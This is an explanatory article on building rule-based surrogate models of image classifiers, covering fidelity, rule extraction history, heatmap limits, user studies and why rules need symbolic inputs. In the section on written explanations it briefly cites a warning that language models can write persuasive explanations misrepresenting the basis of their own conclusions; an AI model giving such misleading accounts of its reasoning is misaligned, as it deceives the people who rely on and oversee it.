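# Global symbolic surrogate models of image classifiers: their appeal and the problem of symbolic inputs

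## What is a global symbolic surrogate of an image classifier?

A global symbolic surrogate of an image classifier is a set of logical rules, or a similarly readable model such as a decision tree, that researchers build to reproduce the classifier's decisions across its whole range of inputs. An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "bedroom" or "kitchen". These networks can be very accurate, but what they have learned is stored in millions of numerical weights, and nobody can read the reason for a decision from the weights. If one page of rules returns the same labels as the network, people can debate the rules and check them for mistakes.

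Researchers have extracted rules from neural networks since the late 1980s, at first mostly for tabular data. Images are harder because a rule needs conditions such as "there is a pillow" or "the nose is above the mouth", and an image classifier receives only pixels.

### The classifier

An image classifier is a function f that takes an image x and outputs a class f(x). A computer stores x as a grid of pixels with three numbers each, for red, green and blue. At 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, x consists of 150,528 numbers.

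Between its input and its output, the network computes in layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the previous layer, forms weighted sums of them, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the results on. A layer's results for a given image are called its activations. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the final output matches the labels on a large set of example images. Nobody specifies what the middle layers should represent. *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026), a review of symbolic explanation methods, describes this as both a major strength of deep learning and a complication for anyone who wants an explanation.

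Two designs are common for image classifiers. A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters or kernels, across the image and records how strongly the pixels at each position match each filter. Later layers run their own filters over these records, so they can respond to larger and more complicated patterns. One layer often has hundreds of filters. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Each layer then updates every patch's list with information from the other patches, using a weighting scheme called attention.

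### Symbols first, then rules

A surrogate of f has two parts. The symbol extractor s turns an image into predicates, which are statements that are true or false of the image, of a part of it or of a pair of parts. The rule model g takes the predicates and returns a class. The aim is that

g(s(x)) = f(x)

for as many of the classifier's inputs as possible.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) gives an example of the kind of rule that NeSyFOLD, a framework for extracting rules from convolutional networks, can produce: an image is a bedroom if it has a bed and a pillow and no sink. For some photograph, s might return "bed: true, pillow: true, sink: false", and g would then return "bedroom". If the photograph shows a furniture shop and f has wrongly labelled it a bedroom, the surrogate should still return "bedroom", because it is meant to copy f, including its mistakes.

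Other papers make the same split in different notation. *Concept-RuleNet* (2025) writes an ordinary classifier as a single function from images to classes, and its rule-based counterpart as a concept extractor followed by a rule step and a verification step. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) studies models that keep a trained network's layers frozen, project the activations onto concepts that people can name, and predict the class from the concept scores alone. The extractor in such a model reuses layers from the network. *ERIC* (Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi) also reuses the network's layers. It counts a filter as true for an image when the filter's overall activation exceeds its average over the training images, then uses a decision-tree algorithm to find rules over these true-or-false values. Turning a continuous activation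 into true or false with a threshold is called binarization. The definition does not require s to be readable, and for images s usually contains a neural network of its own.

As for g, Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, give a general recipe. With f as the model to copy, choose g so as to minimise

L(g, f) + λR(g),

where L measures disagreement with f, R measures the complexity of g (say, the number of rules) and λ sets how much agreement the builder will give up for brevity. A large λ yields a short rule list that often disagrees with the classifier. With λ near zero the list may agree almost everywhere and run to thousands of rules, at which point it has stopped being an explanation for anyone.

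### Fidelity and accuracy

Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the surrogate gives the same output as the classifier:

fidelity = (test inputs with g(s(x)) = f(x)) ÷ (all test inputs).

Accuracy has the same form, with the true label in place of f(x). The two measures can differ a good deal. If a classifier is right 90% of the time, a surrogate that copies it perfectly has 100% fidelity and 90% accuracy. A surrogate that corrects all the classifier's mistakes has 100% accuracy and 90% fidelity, so it is the worse surrogate, even though most people would rather use it.

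Fidelity also depends on which inputs are tested. Vidal and Ferry distinguish empirical surrogates, which need to match the original only on a finite set of examples, from faithful ones, which match it on every input in the domain of interest. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) calls the fidelity gap of rules extracted after training "irreducible". That is too strong for surrogates in general, because Vidal and Ferry describe an algorithm that compiles an ensemble of decision trees into one tree with identical behaviour. But even checking whether a given tree matches a given ensemble is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it quickly in every case. For deep image networks, the practical option is to test agreement on a sample.

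### How much a surrogate covers, and in what language

A global surrogate has to match the classifier over its whole input distribution, while a local one covers only a single input and its close variants. LIME, a widely used local method, fits a small linear model around the prediction it explains. Local surrogates usually have the easier task because a complicated decision boundary tends to be simpler within a small region. State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026), in *REASONX*, measured both kinds with decision trees at most three questions deep. On a German credit data set, the global tree agreed with the original model on 76.7% of cases and the local trees on 95.2%. But on another credit data set, Give Me Some Credit, the global tree reached 98.3% and the local trees 87.4%.

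Rules also differ in the logic they use. The bedroom rule is propositional, which means it joins whole statements with "and", "or" and "not". First-order rules have variables that stand for objects, so they can relate one object to another, as in "the image shows a face if it contains an A and a B such that A is a nose, B is a mouth and A is above B". Inductive logic programming (ILP) is the branch of machine learning that learns such rules from positive and negative examples. Ordinary decision trees give only propositional rules.

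### Rule extraction since the 1980s

Extraction methods are usually sorted by how much they use the network's internals, a scheme from a 1995 survey by Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and learn rules from its inputs and outputs alone. Decompositional methods extract rules for individual units and combine them to describe the whole network. Eclectic methods mix the two approaches. According to Alsowail, Ho and Mackie (2026) in *From MLPs to Logic*, decompositional methods stay close to the network but need a lot of computation, while pedagogical methods scale better and work with any architecture. Townsend and colleagues call their own method mostly decompositional, since its rules are about filters, and partly pedagogical, since it treats the earlier layers as a black box.

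The early systems were built for small networks. Stephen Gallant's connectionist expert systems of 1988 used units that switch on when their input passes a threshold, which makes them easy to restate as "if A and B, then C". KBANN, from the early 1990s, built a network from rules written by experts, trained it and then extracted the revised rules. Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* uses validity interval analysis, which passes ranges of activation through the network to check whether an if-then rule holds for every input in a region.

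TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, published in the mid-1990s, is the classic pedagogical method. Earlier general-purpose algorithms, they argued, assumed that every hidden unit behaves like a threshold switch, and typically produced rule sets far too complex to understand. TREPAN assumes nothing about the hidden units. It uses the network as an oracle, a source that will label any example on request, and grows a decision tree as follows:

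1. The network labels all the training examples, and these labels replace the true ones.
2. The algorithm picks the tree node where there is most fidelity to gain, scoring each node as the share of examples that reach it times the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree.
3. It chooses a question to ask at that node. If too few training examples reach the node, it makes up new ones that satisfy all the earlier answers on the path, and the network labels those as well. In the experiments at least 1,000 examples stood behind every question.
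4. It stops at a node once nearly all examples there get the same label, and stops altogether when the tree reaches a size limit (15 questions in the experiments).

The questions can take an "m-of-n" form, such as "are at least two of these three conditions true?", which combines several ordinary questions into one.

Craven and Shavlik tried TREPAN on four tasks and compared its trees with those of C4.5, a standard algorithm that learns a tree directly from the data:

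| Task | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | C4.5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 71.0% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 84.4% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 90.3% |
| Congressional voting | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 89.2% |

On every task the tree that copied the network was more accurate than the C4.5 tree, though the difference was not statistically significant on the promoter task (deciding whether a stretch of DNA is a site where the copying of a gene begins). The ability to ask for more labels probably helped, since C4.5 has fewer and fewer examples to work with as its tree gets deeper. The promoter task also shows that fidelity and accuracy can differ in real data, because the tree was right more often than it agreed with the network. With two classes, exactly one of them is right whenever they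 disagree, so the figures imply that only the tree was right on about 6% of test cases and only the network on about 9%. The networks were small, with a single hidden layer of at most 40 units, and three of the four data sets had fewer than 500 examples.

Work on extraction has continued in the deep learning era. Stan and colleagues reviewed 273 studies from January 2017 to June 2025, 79 of which extract symbolic knowledge from a trained network.

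### Explaining a classifier or replacing it

People build rule models of this kind either to understand the original classifier, which stays in use, or to replace it with the rules. The procedure can be identical up to the last step, but success is judged differently for each purpose.

Alsowail and colleagues trained a neural network on the Wisconsin Breast Cancer data, copied it with a decision tree and turned the tree into 14 rules, which they compiled into a new model that predicts in the network's place. The network's accuracy was 0.94 and that of the 14 rules was 0.89. When they deleted three of the rules, accuracy rose to 0.92. The shorter list is a better replacement for the network because it has fewer rules and predicts more accurately. Its fidelity would have to be measured again before it could be judged as an explanation of the network, because it may have gained accuracy by departing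 from the network's predictions. It is also disputed whether even high fidelity would mean that the rules explain why the network makes its predictions.

### A case where the symbols come free

Each row of the Adult Income census data set describes a person, with columns such as age, education, weekly working hours and capital gain. The task is to predict whether the person earns more than $50,000 a year. State and colleagues trained XGBoost, a method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, and got an accuracy of 0.851. A person can't follow a sum of that many trees, so the researchers trained a single tree, three questions deep, to predict XGBoost's outputs. On held-out rows, this tree agreed with XGBoost 92.1% of the time. A deeper tree would have agreed more often, but its rules would have been longer.

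One record State and colleagues examine belongs to a 41-year-old man with an education code of 10. The rule that covers him predicts an income above $50,000 if capital gain is above 7,073.5 and the education code is at most 12.5. XGBoost makes the same prediction for an estimated 99.4% of the cases this rule covers. According to the surrogate, the prediction would change to below $50,000 if his capital gain were at most 4,243.5 and his capital losses at most 1,805, with his education code unchanged. To check this, they sampled points from the region these conditions describe and ran XGBoost on them, and it predicted an income below $50,000 for 99.8% of them.

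State and colleagues trained a tree of the same depth on the true incomes, without using XGBoost. It classifies the same man by capital gain and age, and its rule doesn't include education. They take this as a difference between the two models. They may be right, but the surrogate disagrees with XGBoost on 8% of rows, so it could also be using a column that XGBoost hardly uses.

In this example the symbol extractor had almost nothing to do, because the learning algorithm could use the table as it was. "Age is above 20" is already a predicate. The column header supplies its name, and comparing the number in the cell with 20 determines whether it is true. The breast-cancer data were just as convenient, with columns such as "mean radius", but they began as microscope images. Before any classifier was trained, people had traced the cell nuclei on a screen and software had measured them.

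An image classifier receives only pixel values, with no table of named features such as "nose". At the size given above, its input can be treated as a table with 150,528 columns, but each column holds a single color value for a single pixel, such as "red, row 112, column 87".

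## What can rules express that heatmaps cannot?

Most explanations of image classifiers are pictures, so they don't need named features. A heatmap is a copy of the input image with colour laid over the regions that most influenced the classifier's decision. Rabold (2024), in *Relational Explanations for Visual Domains*, calls such methods the gold standard for image models and says they can expose flaws that a network has learned from biased training data. Anyone who wants rules instead has to show that heatmaps leave something out.

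### How heatmap methods work

Grad-CAM, a widely used method, works from the activations of a convolutional network. For one layer, it calculates how strongly the score of the chosen class would respond to a small change in each activation. Averaging these values over the activation map Aᵢ of filter i gives that filter a weight αᵢ. The heatmap is

max(0, α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + … + αₖAₖ),

enlarged to the size of the image. Bright regions are places where filters that favour the class responded strongly.

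LIME needs no access to the network's activations or weights:

1. It divides the image into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. It makes many copies of the image and hides a random selection of superpixels in each, by blacking them out or filling them with their average colour.
3. The classifier processes every copy.
4. LIME fits a linear formula w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ to the classifier's outputs, where zᵢ is 1 if superpixel i is visible and 0 if it is hidden. Copies that resemble the original count for more.

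In LIME, a superpixel with a large positive weight supports the decision, and one with a negative weight counts against it. LIME therefore uses symbols of a sort, statements like "superpixel 14 is visible", but superpixel 14 has no counterpart in any other image. Each visible superpixel adds its weight regardless of which others are visible. LIME also hides superpixels but never moves them, so it cannot test whether the output depends on the nose being above the mouth.

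### Five things a heatmap leaves out

*Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP* (Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid, 2021) argues that a heatmap can only show a conjunction, such as that this region mattered and so did that one. It lists five kinds of information that heatmaps lose: attribute values, quantification, negation, relations and recursion. The table gives the paper's examples for the first four, with a simplified rule for each. The rules use notation from the programming language Prolog, in which ":-" means "if", a comma means "and", and capital letters are variables.

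| Kind of information | What the heatmap highlights | What a rule can state |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute value | The eye region of a face | `pain(X) :- contains(X, E), isa(E, eye), tightened(E).` |
| Quantification | All the blowholes (small cavities) in a metal rim | `accept(X) :- forall(blowhole(B, X), smaller(B, half_mm)).` |
| Negation | A flower in a person's hand | `harmless(X) :- person(X), not (holds(X, W), weapon(W)).` |
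| Relation | The windows of a building | `tower(X) :- window(A, X), window(B, X), top_of(A, B).` |

Tightened eyelids indicate pain and wide-open eyes indicate startle, but the heatmap marks the same region in both cases. The rim's heatmap may even mislead. Its bright blowholes look like a reason to reject the part, but the part is accepted because every blowhole is smaller than half a millimetre. The person with the flower counts as harmless because there is no weapon, and a heatmap cannot highlight a missing weapon because it has no pixels. LIME's negative weights don't help, since they also belong to things in the picture. Windows stacked above each other suggest a tower and windows side by side suggest a bungalow, but both heatmaps show highlighted windows.

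Their example of recursion is a circle of stones containing a sequence, of any length, that increases in size. A rule can define such a sequence by referring to itself: a row of stones is increasing if it has only one stone, or if its first stone is smaller than its second and the rest of the row is increasing.

These examples are illustrations, and Rabold and colleagues did not run heatmap methods on them. A viewer can see the picture under a heatmap's colours and notice that the highlighted windows are stacked, but still has to guess whether the stacking, the number of windows, or the colour of the frames affected the classifier's output. A rule gives one answer, which people can then check.

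The five gaps also differ in how expressive the logic must be to close them. Propositional rules are enough for attribute values and absences, as in the bedroom rule from NeSyFOLD, which contains "no sink". Quantification and relations need variables, unless someone computes a statement such as "all blowholes are small" in advance and supplies it as a single feature. A surrogate could also state a recursive rule, but its learning algorithm would have trouble finding it. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues note in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018) that general-purpose ILP systems do not fully support learning recursive programs.

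### Adding rules to LIME

The first attempts to close these gaps kept LIME's local approach but replaced its linear formula with rules. In an early test, Rabold and his co-authors drew pictures of imaginary ancient graves and labelled a grave "iron age" if it contained three neighbouring stones of increasing size. They gave Aleph, an ILP program, ten positive and ten negative examples. Aleph learned one rule that matched a rule the researchers had used for labelling, and another that was too specific and did not capture the growing sequence. The test involved no neural network, and the symbols came directly from the program that drew the pictures.

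Their later method, LIME-Aleph, explains the decisions of real classifiers. LIME first picks the few superpixels with the largest weights, positive or negative. The program names the colour of each one and works out their positions relative to each other. For every relation, it then swaps the two parts in the image, for example moving a green block from the left of a blue one to the right, and has the classifier label the altered image. These swaps provide information about position that plain LIME does not collect. Aleph learns a rule from the original and altered versions.

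Rabold reports testing LIME-Aleph on small images of coloured blocks. For a classifier trained to recognise "green left of blue", it recovered exactly that rule. The next classifier recognised a "tower", a blue block with a green and a cyan block stacked on it in either order. With three superpixels, LIME-Aleph found the rule that a cyan block sits on another block, and with four, that a cyan block is somewhere above a blue one. Both rules are true of the tower in the picture but too general, and neither includes the green block. The method also requires swapping two parts of an image without leaving a hole, which is easy with square blocks on a grid but often impossible in a photograph.

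### What a global rule set adds

Local rules still explain one image at a time. An engineer who wants to know how a classifier behaves on a million photographs would have to read many rules and guess the pattern. In *Concept Embedding Analysis*, Schwalbe (2022) argues that global explanations are more practical because they hold for far more cases than anyone could cover by inspecting local ones. She points to safety assessment in the car industry, where the functional safety standard ISO 26262 treats manual inspection of algorithms as an important measure.

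A global rule also lets people look for mistakes that no test image has yet revealed. Someone who reads "bedroom if bed and pillow and no sink" may remember that some bedrooms have a sink, and can then run the classifier on photographs of such rooms. They have found a fault in the classifier if it rejects these rooms, and an error in the surrogate if it accepts them. With heatmaps alone, they would first have to come across a misclassified bedroom, and even then the heatmap might not show that the sink was the problem. Schwalbe describes this kind of check as a search for behaviour that violates prior knowledge, such as that eyes usually belong to something that can move.

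Rules are also a convenient way to record the reasons for decisions. Stan and colleagues recommend extracting them when an organisation needs such a record but does not want to retrain its network. They also warn that the rules and the network can gradually stop matching, a problem called surrogate drift.

Rules also appeal because people can edit them. A domain expert can delete a bad condition from a rule in seconds, which nobody can do with a heatmap. *Editable XAI* (2026) uses explanations that people and the AI system can both edit, and it includes a short tutorial and a quiz to make sure that participants can read a rule. But deleting a condition changes only the surrogate, so the classifier will keep rejecting bedrooms with sinks until somebody retrains it or replaces it with the edited rules.

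### Do people understand rules better?

Advocates of rules often appeal to a standard that the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed in 1988. A weak learning system improves with more data. A strong one also expresses what it has learned in symbolic form. An ultra-strong one can also teach it to people, who then perform better than if they had studied the data alone. Most neural networks meet only the weak criterion. Any rule learner meets the strong one, but whether it is ultra-strong depends on how well people perform after learning its rules.

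Muggleton and colleagues turned this into an experiment. They defined a program's comprehensibility as the average accuracy with which people can use it to classify new cases after studying it briefly and putting it away. In their first study, they analysed the answers of 78 cognitive science students who had all taken a course in Prolog. Each student read four short programs that defined family relations such as "grandparent" and "ancestor" under the meaningless name "p", and answered seven questions about each program. Some students saw the conditions named "father" and "mother", while others saw "q1" and "q2".

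Students who could say what a program meant answered more questions correctly. On the grandparent program they averaged 6.56 out of 7, compared with 5.04 for those who named it wrongly, and on the ancestor program 5.75 compared with 3.08. Stronger students may do better at both tasks, so this doesn't prove that recognising the meaning caused the higher scores. Adding a helper condition for "parent" shortened the great-grandparent program from eight rules to three, but it raised scores only for students who saw meaningless names and had to name the program after answering. Even for them, the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.09).

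The second study tested Michie's ultra-strong criterion with a made-up chemistry problem that had the same structure as the grandparent relation. Participants could not work out the relation from examples, but they applied it correctly once they had the definition that Metagol, an ILP system, had learned. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls this the first experimental demonstration of ultra-strong machine learning. The study is good evidence that people can use a relational rule they would not have found themselves. It is much weaker evidence about image classifiers, because it used no photographs or heatmaps and its rule was a correct definition of the concept, whereas a surrogate's rule has to help people predict a classifier that may be wrong.

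Later results have been mixed. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (Ai and Langer, 2022) cites an earlier study in which machine-learned explanations helped some people learn a game and harmed others. A larger trial, reported in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025), asked people to choose the most informative test for finding a fault in an electrical circuit. Of the 144 participants in the analysis, 40 learned by themselves, 62 read explanations that language models had written from ILP programs, and 42 read short explanations by experts. The groups did not differ significantly on circuits or on either of two related tasks. In an exploratory analysis of the 56 people who had started well, the expert explanations helped on circuits, but the longer ones from the language models did not. Ai and colleagues suggest that an explanation stops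 helping when absorbing it takes more effort than solving the problem.

Length therefore matters for a surrogate, which may have many rules. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a 2018 experiment by Narayanan and colleagues with 100 participants, in which larger explanations and repeated variables made people slower and less satisfied. For explanations built from visual concepts, *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) cites work by Ramaswamy and colleagues, who recommend using at most 32 concepts. The largest group of their participants preferred fewer than 16, and accuracy was highest with at most eight. However, *Rules or Weights?* (2026), a user study on tables of wine and mushroom data, found no significant effect of complexity. Its participants did better when they could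 see the rules than when they couldn't, but they seemed to find rules harder to remember than lists of feature weights.

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared rules with heatmaps for the same image classifier. Recent experiments compare visual explanations with one another. The 43 participants in *MorphoSHAP* (2026) judged four kinds of heatmap, and *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) studied heatmaps, concepts and example images for bird recognition. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) tested whether explanations help people predict the classifier's output, which is the test that would suit a comparison with rules. People did worse with uninformative heatmaps than with no explanation.

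The nearest substitute is a rating study by Rabold and co-authors. Participants learned what counts as an arch (two pillars that do not touch and that support a block) and rated how helpful different explanations were on a five-point scale. They rated a drawing of an arch above the rule for grasping the general concept (4.70 to 4.45), but preferred the rule for understanding why a particular structure was an arch (4.56 to 4.27). They rated a "near miss", such as a drawing in which the pillars touch, above the rule for understanding what is not an arch (3.95 to 3.25), even though the rule stated that the pillars must not touch. These ratings are opinions, not test scores, but they suggest showing rules and pictures together.

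According to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, rule-based explanations often made users rely more on an AI system's predictions, including wrong ones. In a loan-approval study, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), 12 participants called the rules useful and easy to understand, but 12 said they were hard to understand, partly because nothing explained the reasoning behind them.

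### Could better heatmaps or written explanations do the job?

So far this section has compared rules with plain heatmaps, but researchers have improved on those. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen et al., 2025) points out that a heatmap can show why a classifier chose "husky" rather than "Shih Tzu", as well as why it chose "husky" at all. Other methods attach concepts to the coloured regions. *ConEx* (2026) produces a separate heatmap for each concept and tested whether 58 people could match a highlighted concept to the right set of example images. *SketchXplain* (2026) argues that heatmaps lack meaning and that concept explanations lack a link to the image, and combines the two in a sketch.

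If concepts can be as specific as "tightened eyelid", heatmaps labelled with them can express attribute values. They can also partly express negation. The bird study crossed out concepts that were missing from an image, and a model that gives "weapon" a negative weight can show that the absence of a weapon counted in a person's favour. For many classifiers, this may be enough. If a network recognises zebras by their stripes, a heatmap labelled "stripes" is a better explanation than a page of logical rules.

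Relations are harder to add. A list of concepts with scores can include "nose" and "mouth", but it can include "nose above mouth" only if somebody defines that as a separate concept. Ten kinds of part and four directions give 180 such statements, not counting combinations. First-order rules can express all of them using ten names and four relations. Concept heatmaps are also usually local, so the auditor still has just as many images to read.

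Written explanations have no such limits. Given a photograph and the classifier's label, a multimodal model, meaning one that processes both images and text, will write "this is a tower because the windows are stacked". This sentence contains a relation, and the model could just as easily write one with a negation or a quantifier. But the explanation may describe why a person would call the building a tower, with no connection to what the classifier computed. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* warns that language models can write persuasive explanations that misrepresent the basis of their own conclusions, and here the model would be explaining a different model's conclusion. In the trial by Ai and colleagues, other language models rated the machine-written explanations highly, yet the explanations taught people nothing measurable, which is a reason not to judge such text by how good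 it sounds.

A set of rules can also be wrong about the classifier, but researchers can measure its fidelity. To measure the fidelity of the sentence about stacked windows, they would first have to turn "window" and "stacked" into predicates that a program can evaluate on any image.

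## Why do rules need symbols that images do not supply?

Rabold and colleagues say that symbolic surrogates need symbolic inputs, which most computer vision tasks do not supply. A rule learner can use pixels directly, since a statement such as "Number 4,017 in the list of pixel values is above 0.6" is true or false of every 224 by 224 image. But that statement is not a symbolic input, because its meaning changes from one picture to the next.

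### What happens to a pixel when the object moves

If a computer stores the image pixel by pixel from the top left, the 4,017th number is the blue value in row 6, column 219, near the top right corner. That pixel may be part of the sky in one photograph and part of a curtain in the next.

Even in photographs of a single object, a pixel's value has no fixed meaning. Suppose a rule for faces tests a pixel that falls on a nostril. If the person moves slightly to the right, the same pixel falls on the cheek. If the person comes closer, the nose covers more pixels and its edges fall in different places. If the light dims by half, a value of 0.7 drops to 0.35 and no longer passes a threshold of 0.6, although the pixel still shows the same spot on the nose. A rule that compares two pixels ("this one is darker than that one") might still work after the light changed, but it would fail when the face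 moved.

A very long rule list could cover every position separately. An object that fits into a box of 50 by 50 pixels can take 175 × 175 = 30,625 positions in the image, and each would need further rules for different sizes, angles and lighting. A convolutional network avoids much of this work because it applies the same filter at every position. A rule can only do the same if its condition already contains a symbol, such as "nose" in "there is a nose somewhere in the image".

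### What a usable symbol must provide

For a rule learner to work with images as it does with tables, the symbol extractor has to supply four things:

- Discrete values. Rules work with true and false, but brightness and activations vary continuously. Somebody has to choose the point at which a nose-like patch counts as a nose.
- Names that keep their meaning from one image to the next. LIME's "superpixel 14" fails here, which is one reason why its explanations stay local.
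- Separate objects. The variables in a first-order rule have to stand for something. If a face has two eyes, each needs its own identifier, such as e1 and e2, with a note that both are eyes. Otherwise no rule can state that one is to the left of the other.
- Relations between the objects, with a definition that a program can apply. Rabold and colleagues count part A as `top_of` part B if A's centre is higher and the horizontal distance between the centres is at most about twice the vertical distance. A part that is diagonally above another can therefore be both `top_of` and `left_of` it.

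Omissions from a description can do as much damage as errors. Rabold and colleagues rely on the closed-world assumption, which treats anything the description does not state as false. If the extractor misses the sink in a room with a bed and a pillow, the rule "bedroom if bed and pillow and no sink" will therefore apply to that room. Rules about absences are reliable only if the extractor rarely overlooks anything.

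### The ceiling on fidelity

A description can meet all four requirements and still omit what the classifier responds to. The rule model g receives only the description s(x), so it must return the same class for any two images with the same description. If the classifier f returns different classes for two such images, g will disagree with f on at least one, whatever rules it contains.

This puts a ceiling on fidelity. Consider all the images that share a description d. Since g has to give all of them one class, it agrees with f most often if it picks the class that f returns most often for that group. Adding up the groups, each weighted by its share P(d) of all images, gives

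highest possible fidelity = Σ_d P(d) · max_y P(f(x) = y | s(x) = d).

Suppose the only predicate is "striped" and the task is to copy a zebra classifier on 100 images. The classifier labels 36 of the 40 striped images as zebras, and 3 of the 60 others. The best rule is "zebra if striped", which agrees with the classifier on 36 + 57 = 93 images, so no rule using only this predicate can exceed 93% agreement.

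The ceiling is much lower for the face images that Rabold and colleagues used. Half of their 1,998 test images have the eyes, nose and mouth in the correct places, and the other half have the same kinds of part scrambled. If the description only lists which parts an image contains, it is the same for every image, and the sum has a single term. The three networks in the experiment labelled more than 99% of the images correctly, so each returned "face" for about half of them. The ceiling is therefore about 50% and at most 51%, and a longer rule list or a better learning algorithm would not raise it.

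Position predicates raise the ceiling, as a simplified version of the task shows. A face has two places for the eyes at the same height, one below them for the nose and one at the bottom for the mouth. If the eyes are interchangeable, there are twelve ways to fill these four places, and one is correct. Suppose the scrambled images use the eleven wrong arrangements equally often and the classifier makes no mistakes. The nose is higher than the mouth in the correct arrangement and in four of the wrong ones.

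| What the description includes | Highest possible fidelity |
|---|---|
| Which parts the image contains | 50% |
| Also whether the nose is above the mouth | 82% |
| Also whether another part is above the nose | 100% |

The second predicate rules out the four remaining errors because they all have the nose in an eye's place, with nothing above it. In the real experiment, rules with position predicates agreed with the three networks on 99.05% to 99.75% of the test images, so the highest agreement that rules using those descriptions can reach must be at least that high.

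Adding a predicate can never lower the ceiling, because it only splits groups of images into smaller ones. At the extreme, a complete list of pixel values has a ceiling of practically 100%, since hardly any two photographs are identical. But each group then contains only one image, so a rule about that group doesn't apply to new photographs. A good set of symbols has to separate images that the classifier treats differently while still grouping enough images together for rules to hold for new ones.

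Small groups also make the ceiling hard to measure. With 112 yes-or-no concepts, there are about 5 × 10³³ possible descriptions, so nearly every image in a test set of a few thousand may have its own. The formula would then give a figure near 100% that no rule could reach on new images. Training a flexible model on the descriptions and testing it on images it was not trained on gives a more useful estimate.

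### Completeness

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced a closely related measure. They cut a trained network at one layer and replace that layer's activations with concept scores. A small additional network learns to turn the scores back into activations, and the remaining layers of the original network complete the prediction. The completeness of the concepts is

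(best accuracy from the concept scores − chance) ÷ (accuracy of the original network − chance).

A completeness of 1 means the concept scores alone are enough to predict as accurately as the network, and 0 means they are no better than guessing. For a network that judged film reviews with 90% accuracy, Yeh and colleagues found four concepts with a completeness of 0.97. If guessing is right half the time, predictions from those four concepts are about 89% accurate.

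This measure uses the true labels, whereas a surrogate has to match the classifier's outputs. Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, therefore put the outputs in place of the labels. For a single yes-or-no concept c and a model h that outputs +1 or −1, they prove that the main term in completeness equals

½ + ½ Σ_ℓ |E[h(x) | c(x) = ℓ]| · P(c(x) = ℓ),

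where E stands for the average and ℓ runs over the two values of the concept. In the zebra example, the average output is 0.8 for the striped images and −0.9 for the others. The formula gives ½ + ½ (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 0.93, which is the fidelity ceiling from before. The two calculations always agree, because an average output of 0.8 means that the classifier returns the more common answer for 90% of the group.

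A set of concepts can be useless for prediction if one is missing. Yeh and colleagues imagine a model that depends on a set of concepts, each true or false at random like a coin flip, and returns 1 if an odd number of them are true. Someone who has all the concepts can predict the output perfectly. Without one of them, even the best guess is right only half the time, and completeness falls from 1 to 0. A researcher who added the concepts one by one would see no improvement until the last. Real classifiers are unlikely to be this extreme, but the example shows why it is risky to judge a concept by how much it helps on its own.

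*Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) recommends labelling more concepts when completeness is too low. Rabold and colleagues did not check the completeness of their face concepts, but they suggest starting with a much larger set because ILP is good at discarding irrelevant information. They also suggest using concepts mined from the network itself, which people may find harder to interpret.

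Even a long list of human concepts can be far from enough to predict an image's class. CUB, a standard data set for concept-based models, has photographs of 200 bird species with labels for attributes such as beak shape and wing colour. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, trained several kinds of model to predict the species from these labels alone. The best was right 37.5% of the time. Widely used image models that are supposed to predict through the same concepts have reported accuracies above 70%.

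Saralajew and colleagues do not treat 37.5% as a strict limit, since the labels contain errors and an image may show gradations that a yes-or-no label cannot record. The figure also measures accuracy, not fidelity. But if rules over these labels could do no better, they would be poor surrogates for a good classifier. Suppose a classifier is right on 80% of photographs. The rules could match its correct answers on at most 37.5% of photographs, because they would be correct there too. Even if they also matched all its mistakes, on the other 20%, their fidelity could not exceed 57.5%.

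### The cost of labels

More concepts mean more labels, and people have to provide them for a large number of images. Schwalbe compiled the sizes of data sets that researchers have used to study concepts in image networks. Four of them show the range:

| Data set | Images | Concepts | Main form of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broden (objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures, colours) | 63,305 | 1,197 | Outlines, accurate to the pixel |
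| CUB (birds) | 11,788 | 312 attributes, 15 part locations | Yes-or-no labels and points |
| CelebA (portraits) | 202,599 | 40 | Yes-or-no labels |
| FASSEG (faces) | 270 | 3 | Outlines, accurate to the pixel |

The form of the labels matters as much as their number. A yes-or-no label for "nose" is enough for `contains`, but `top_of` needs a location. Relational rules therefore require annotators to mark points or outlines, which takes longer than ticking a box. Rabold and colleagues avoided this work because they had pasted the facial parts into their images and knew where each one was.

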